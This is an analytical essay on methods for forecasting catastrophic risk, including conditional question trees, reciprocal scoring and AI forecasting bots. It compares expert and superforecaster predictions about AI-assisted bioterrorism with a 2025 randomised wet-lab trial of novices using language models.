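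Some early questions aren't worth asking. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock give the example of a tree that begins with whether the Red Sox win the World Series, which has no bearing on AI. They propose scoring a question by the gap between the panel's average forecasts in the two branches, divided by the spread of members' forecasts within each branch. Suppose the average is 12% if the event happens and 4% if it doesn't. With a typical spread of 4 points in each branch the score is 2, and with a spread of 16 it is 0.5. This method favors questions whose answers would bring the members' forecasts closer together, but a question would also score well if the members shared a mistake.

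In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues applied the idea to extinction caused by AI. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would change their minds, and turned the answers into 75 questions about possible events. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their forecast of extinction. Questions were scored by the expected change, so an event that would greatly change the forecast but almost certainly won't happen scored low.

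For questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. The best popular question provided only 0.28% of the information that the forecasters would get from knowing for certain whether AI causes extinction, while the best interview question provided 6.3%. That interview question concerned whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and meet an ineffectual response, which is itself a rare catastrophe. A tree works best when its early questions are both informative and likely to be settled by ordinary events, but these requirements conflict.

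Building the trees also took a lot of work, with more than 20 interviews to conduct and 75 questions to write. The scores are forecasts of how people will change their minds, and until the questions resolve, nobody knows whether a superforecaster who said they would become much more worried will do so.

A claim about a physical threat may suit this method better than a claim about AI does, because laboratories can test some of the steps in the mechanism. The proposed experiments on whether predators would eat mirror bacteria are an obvious first branch.

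### Rewarding people for predicting each other

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to reward forecasts that nobody can check. Good forecasters are divided into two teams that can't communicate, and each person is paid according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. If everybody expects the other team to work hard and answer honestly, the best strategy is to do the same.

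Rewarding forecasters for matching each other can also reward worse strategies than doing the research. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie have to say how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and win a prize if their answers match. They might all research the question and say 500 million, look it up quickly and say 100 million, or do no research and say zero. Once they have all settled on one of these strategies, none of them gains by changing alone. The paper's solution is for everyone to know that at least one person, Anna, always does the research, and to expect that others who do it will reach the same figure. The others can then win only by matching her answer.

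In an experiment with questions that did resolve, people working under this rule were as accurate as people paid for being right, and both groups did better than people with neither incentive. The researchers then had two teams of superforecasters estimate how 13 American policies would affect deaths from COVID-19, an effect no one can observe directly. The teams largely agreed.

The method has a particular problem with cross-disciplinary claims, because someone who knows a relevant fact gains nothing by using it if the other team won't know it. The paper answers that in a team of 50, if each member has a 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. That is reassuring for facts that a good search would turn up. But if only a specialist would understand why the fact matters, and each member of the other team has a 0.1% chance of noticing it, the chance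 that they all miss it is 95%. An immunologist who spotted the one flaw in a threat claim would then earn more by not mentioning it.

In the 2022 tournament, the people who were best at predicting other participants' estimates gave lower estimates for every risk. But most people assume that others think roughly as they do, so someone whose own views are close to the middle will predict the middle well, whether or not it is right. Their skill at predicting other participants therefore doesn't show that the lower estimates are more accurate.

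### A physical claim that resolved in weeks

On 22 July 2023, researchers in South Korea announced that a material they called LK-99 conducted electricity without resistance at room temperature and ordinary pressure. Every known superconductor needs either extreme cold or enormous pressure, and many physicists were sceptical from the first day. But the material was cheap and quick to make, so laboratories in several countries had samples within a couple of weeks, and traders on prediction markets were betting on whether the result would hold up.

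At the beginning of August, Sinéad Griffin, a physicist at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, posted calculations showing that the material might have electronic features often found in superconductors. At about the same time, a video from a Chinese university seemed to show a speck of it tilting up above a magnet. Prices jumped. Neither piece of news justified a large jump, because Griffin hadn't shown that the material was a superconductor, and a speck of ordinary magnetic material can tilt in the same way. If the video was one and a half times as likely if the material was a superconductor as if it wasn't, a trader who had put the chance of superconductivity at 20% should have raised it to about 27%.

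Then researchers measured samples and found plenty of resistance. On 7 August a centre for condensed-matter theory at the University of Maryland declared that the material was not a superconductor, and prices collapsed. Within another week or so researchers had explained the original result. Copper sulphide, an impurity, changes structure near the temperature at which the Korean team had seen resistance plunge. A group at a Max Planck Institute in Stuttgart made pure crystals of the material and found that they were insulators.

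The sceptical specialists were right throughout, while the traders moved away from their view before coming to share it. One claim can't show that specialists generally beat markets, and a trader who said 30% in early August wasn't necessarily foolish, because things with a 30% chance usually don't happen. Many laboratories could check this claim, whereas only one experimental group had worked on nanofactories. The claim was also a single link, since it concerned one property of one material.

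### Where AI forecasters stand

AI systems can now forecast about as well as the best people, at least on questions that resolve soon. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professionals from the forecasting site Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from luck. They had led by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 20 in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Adding more bots to the team made its forecasts worse, and a team of all 274 finished 12 points behind.

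A second comparison supports the same conclusion. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, although the institute had last collected human forecasts in 2024. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He changed his mind in August 2026, as he explains in *Tetlock Among the Machines*.

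Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that it hasn't seen AI match superforecasters in its own work, though it admits that the sample is small. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, and Wilson's results make its objection hard to sustain for short-term questions. *The copier line* points out that ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price for some questions, and that none of 527 forecasters had demonstrably beaten that price. A system can therefore score well on those questions by copying the price, but there is no useful market price to copy for a mechanism that only a handful of people have studied.

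All this evidence comes from questions that resolve. According to Metaculus, typical questions in the spring contest asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by the middle of March. The bots have shown that they can find the relevant news and judge how much it matters, which would be useful for the near questions on a conditional tree. But their record, like the superforecasters', doesn't show whether they can forecast remote outcomes. The superforecasters' accuracy over three years was not associated with any particular view of 2100.

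Bot forecasts may also be biased. Metaculus runs dozens of its own bots and tells them in its standard instructions that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, because the world mostly changes slowly. This is excellent advice for questions about the next few months. But the sceptics in the 2023 project started from the same assumption, so a bot that follows the advice and gives a low probability of catastrophe is repeating their premise.

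## AI and engineered epidemics: forecasts checked against experiments

Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, but an experiment can sometimes test one step in a proposed threat within weeks. In the summer of 2025, researchers ran such an experiment on the claim that language models could help someone cause an epidemic. Experts and superforecasters had already estimated how much AI might raise that risk, and a second panel predicted the experiment's result before learning it.

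### From a test score to an epidemic

Assessing the claim takes at least four kinds of expertise. People who evaluate language models can measure how well a model answers questions about biology. Laboratory scientists know whether good answers are enough for a beginner to do work that professionals learn through practice. Terrorism researchers study how many people would attempt an attack, and epidemiologists can judge whether an outbreak would spread or die out. An AI company that tests its own model usually gets a result for the first of these questions and has to guess at the rest.

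In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) tried to turn such results into an estimate of the risk from attacks by individuals or very small groups. The model starts with the number of people who have a given level of training. It then estimates how many of them could do the laboratory work without being stopped, how many of those would try in a given year, how often an attempt would start an epidemic, and how many people would die.

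Righetti put the chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% a year, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%. It would rise to about 1%, with a range of 0.15% to 13%, if AI gave another tenth of science graduates the necessary laboratory skill and also helped with planning. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. They were responding to Righetti's analysis, so their rough agreement supports it less than eleven independent estimates would.

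In this scenario the number of capable people rises about elevenfold but the risk only about sevenfold, largely because Righetti assumes that the newly capable are less likely to try than trained biologists. The assumed rates of attempts are less than one person per million per year, and there have been too few attacks to check them. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, mentions recent evidence about intentions from Anthropic, which had disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. Asking for such help is not the same as attempting an attack, and nobody knows how many similar requests went unnoticed.

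### The July 2025 forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. They then gave conditional forecasts for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a stated capability, and for several safeguards. Some of the experts' medians follow.

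| Condition | Risk per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to do dangerous laboratory work | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on models and screening of orders for synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

A constant annual risk of 0.3% adds up to about 3% over ten years, and one of 1.5% to about 14%. The institute describes the superforecasters' results as "similar", but in the 2022 tournament their estimates for biological catastrophes were much lower than the experts'.

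The fall to 0.4% is from 1.25%, because participants judged the safeguards in the laboratory scenarios. The abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gives only the 1.5% and the 0.4%, so a reader could easily think that safeguards had cancelled the increase from the troubleshooting test.

The experts also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. The error bars on the institute's chart don't show it either, because they measure how precisely the survey estimated the median. A later survey by the institute, which asked 77 people almost the same question, gives a better idea of the spread. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of them answered 0.005% or less and a quarter answered 1% or more. Those two answers differ by a factor of 200, much more than the fivefold effect of AI.

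### A threshold crossed five years early

Participants also forecast when AI would reach these capabilities. In the survey, which ran from December 2024 to February 2025 according to TIME, the median respondent thought that no model would match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. In April 2025 the nonprofit SecureBio, whose researcher Seth Donoughe was a co-author of the study, announced that leading models could already outperform virologists with doctorates. In its later comparison for the forecasting study, OpenAI's o3 matched the top team. The institute thought that AI had probably met another of the conditions too.

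Most of the 46 experts knew biology, biosecurity or both. The institute did not report whether any of them were experts on how fast language models improve, which is the step the group misjudged. The superforecasters did no better on it. Experts and superforecasters had also underestimated AI in the 2022 tournament, and forecasters were still doing so in the summer of 2026. Leading forecasters then gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*), and it has since solved one.

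TIME's headline on the biology study was "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". The experts had made their forecast about a hypothetical situation, not today's AI, and SecureBio then found that the situation was real. This raises the question of whether 1.5%, the forecast for that situation, should now simply replace 0.3%.

There is a good argument for doing so. A consistent forecaster's overall estimate is the average of the forecasts with and without the condition, weighted by how likely each case is. If the overall estimate is 0.3% and the forecast for a world in which AI passes the test in time is 1.5%, the chance of passing can't be more than 20%, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. The low overall estimate makes sense only for someone who thinks AI will probably fail the test. Once AI has passed it, that person should move to 1.5%, provided they have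 learned nothing else that matters. (A panel's medians need not fit together as neatly as one person's answers.)

But forecasters have usually learned something else. As Alexander explains, a conditional forecast isn't a causal one. For example, a forecaster may expect a bad economy if the opposition wins an election, because a bad economy helps the opposition win. Similarly, someone who expected AI to pass the virology test after 2030 and was told to imagine it passing by early 2026 may have pictured a world in which AI had advanced much faster in every respect. The 1.5% would then include all the other dangers of that world.

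Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that a model able to pass the test would also be a great help in a real laboratory. The risk is 2.3% if it would, and stays at 0.3% if the model is good only at written questions. The conditional forecast is then (0.6 × 2.3%) + (0.4 × 0.3%) = 1.5%. After AI passes the test, this forecaster mostly needs to know whether the model helps in a real laboratory, and they can't learn that from another test score.

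In July 2025 the institute told TIME that it planned to survey the original participants again, which would help show whether they stood by their conditional forecasts, but no follow-up seems to have appeared. The survey of 77 people is the nearest substitute. It took place after SecureBio's result was public, and its median for 2028 was 0.3%, compared with the earlier conditional forecast of 1.5%. Its definition was slightly broader, also counting outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which should have raised the figure. The panels were different, and some people may have expected safeguards to work. Even so, using the 1.5% to predict what a similar panel would say once AI passed the test would have given a figure five times too high.

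The conditional forecast was still useful because it recorded in advance what the experts said would worry them. An expert who gave 1.5% then and gives 0.3% now ought to explain what changed.

### From written plans to laboratory work

The earliest experiments tested planning. In a red-team exercise that RAND published in January 2024, small teams wrote plans for a biological attack. Some had only the internet, while others also had a language model. Expert judges found no significant difference between the two groups' plans. The models were ordinary public ones that sometimes refused to help, and each group had only a few teams. That December, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research on AI and biological risk and found it "nascent, often speculative" and limited in its methods.

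Later studies found larger effects, but they tested only written work, not hands-on work. Novices with language models answered biology questions about four times as accurately as novices without them. In a 2026 test by Anthropic, biologists with doctorates produced better plans with a model than with the internet alone, though the judges didn't consider even the best plan fully workable. These studies used newer models than RAND's did, so they don't contradict its result.

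*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial run by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Over eight weeks they worked alone on five practical tasks that represented different parts of the skill being tested. They had a fully equipped laboratory and were told the goals, but had to work out the methods themselves. Half could use only the internet. The others could also use the best models from three companies, without the usual safety filters. The assessors didn't know which group each participant had been in.

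The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Five of the 76 people with only the internet did so (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with language models (5.2%).

The models may still have helped. People who had them did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant, and they generally got further before failing. Hong and colleagues afterwards added an analysis that pooled all the tasks, and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks.

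The trial was much better at ruling out a high success rate among novices. If the true success rate with language models had been 27%, only about one in a million such trials would have had four or fewer successes among 77 people.

### Who predicted the result

That 27% was the median forecast. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the survey of 77 people already mentioned. Before knowing the results, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices would complete the core tasks. The table shows the medians.

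| | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters were closest on both measures, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists, although the virologists knew the most about laboratory work. None of the differences was statistically significant, and with groups this small they could be due to chance.

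Which group ranks higher also depends on the question. The virologists' main mistake was to overestimate novices in general. They expected language models to raise the success rate from 30% to 40%, a factor of about 1.3, which is close to the 1.4 from the pooled analysis. The superforecasters expected the rate to double. A ratio of two medians is a crude measure, but it suggests that the virologists may have been better at estimating how much the models would help, even though the superforecasters may have had a better idea of how often beginners fail. An analyst who gave the more accurate group all the weight would lose the virologists' closer estimate of the models' effect.

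The trial's designers had also been too optimistic about the novices. They planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4% after consulting experts and running pilot tests.

In the two surveys, forecasters first underestimated models, which matched virologists on a written test years earlier than expected, and then overestimated how much models would help beginners in the laboratory. If the same people made both mistakes, the errors would partly cancel out in an overall estimate of epidemic risk, which might look reasonable even though both steps behind it were wrong. The mistakes were visible because the surveys asked about each step separately.

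### What the trial changed

The forecaster described earlier thought there was a 60% chance that a model able to pass the virology test would also be a great help in a laboratory. If the trial lowers that probability to 20%, the risk falls from 1.5% to (0.2 × 2.3%) + (0.8 × 0.3%) = 0.7%. It doesn't return to 0.3%, because one trial with few successes can't rule out substantial help.

The trial tested only part of the process of causing an epidemic. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials, and participants worked on separate tasks instead of a complete project. The trial also didn't measure what people who already have laboratory training could do, or how many people would want to cause an epidemic. A result of 0% would have been no reason to lower estimates of the risk from skilled attackers or accidents.

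Parry and colleagues asked how forecasts of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would depend on the results of a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 5% of people with language models succeeded, the median forecast was 0.3%. At 25%, with the internet group still at 5%, it was 0.7%, and at 50% it was 1.3%. These answers lie almost on a straight line that starts at about 0.2% when no novices succeed and rises by 0.02 percentage points for each extra percentage point of success. The forecasters therefore answered roughly as if there were a 0.2% risk unrelated to AI-assisted novices, which is plausible because the definition of a human-caused outbreak included laboratory accidents.

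The top of this line also agrees well with the earlier survey, in which experts gave 1.25% if half of non-experts gained a related practical skill. But they gave a higher figure, 1.5%, if a model passed the written test. They may have thought that such a model would also help trained attackers, or they may again have imagined a world in which AI had advanced much further in general.

### Forecasts that moved closer together

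Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, having seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the middle half of the answers spanned a much narrower range.

Lowering the estimate a little was reasonable, since most people had expected the models to help novices more than they did. But the narrower range doesn't show that the forecasts became more accurate. As in a Delphi study, some participants may have learned from the evidence while others moved towards the majority. The survey can't separate these two effects, because everyone saw the trial's results and the other forecasts at the same time. Twelve people also dropped out, which could have narrowed the range by itself.

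The organisers could have separated the two effects by showing half the panel only the trial's results and the other half both the results and the forecasts. If opinions had converged equally within each half, the trial would be the more likely cause. If they had converged only in the half that saw the forecasts, the agreement would be worth much less as evidence.

The 15 people who predicted the trial best still disagreed widely about epidemic risk. Ten were superforecasters and five were biosecurity experts. Their median estimate of the risk was 0.18% before the results and 0.10% afterwards, lower than the whole group's figures. But before the results, the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, a more than 70-fold difference that reflects disagreement about the steps the trial didn't test.

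The outcome in 2028 won't help much in judging the forecasts. If no such epidemic occurs that year, the odds in favour of a 0.2% forecast over a 0.3% forecast will rise by about one part in a thousand.

### Asking again with newer models

The trial's result applies to the models of mid-2025. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) examined the participants' conversations and notebooks to find out why the models had helped so little. They found that the models often gave wrong advice about a part of the work done entirely at a computer, and that the original analysis had missed many of the resulting failures. In the language-model group, 56 people had appeared to complete this part of one task, and only 12 of them (21%) then succeeded in the laboratory. But only 29 had a workable approach, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could have been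 as high as 41%.

Whether people failed because of bad advice or poor manual skill matters for forecasts, because Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make the consequential mistakes that earlier models made. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the next trial could have a very different result, but better advice would help only slowly if manual skill was the main obstacle. They couldn't show that the people who received bad advice would otherwise have succeeded, since some would surely have failed in the laboratory anyway.

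The forecasters expected slow change. After seeing the 2025 results, but before Rodriguez and colleagues published their analysis, they predicted that 7% of people with language models would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of their answers for 2026 ran only from 6% to 7.5%, although chance alone would typically move the result of a trial this size by about three percentage points. They had overestimated success in the 2025 trial, and may then have moved their forecasts too close to its result.

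Asking for conditional forecasts repeatedly can keep them from going out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which four leading language models forecast catastrophes, including human-caused epidemics. The models also predict how capable the best AI will be in six months and give separate risk forecasts for faster and slower progress. In September 2026, assuming progress at the high end of what each model expected raised its forecast of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 about 1.4-fold. After six months, AI's actual progress is known, and the models can be asked about the next six months.

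This is much cheaper than reassembling 68 people, but it may not be very accurate yet. Alexander writes that when the institute tested AI forecasters about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The people he spoke to expected the AI forecasters to have improved since, but thought they were still worse than the best superforecasters.

A repeat of the laboratory trial would let the institute compare the virologists, the superforecasters and the language models. Each group could forecast the success rate beforehand, along with how its estimate of epidemic risk would change if the rate turned out to be 5%, 25% or 50%. The trial would produce the actual rate within months, and anyone could then check whether the groups' risk estimates changed as predicted. In November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still described such a trial as something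 for the future.
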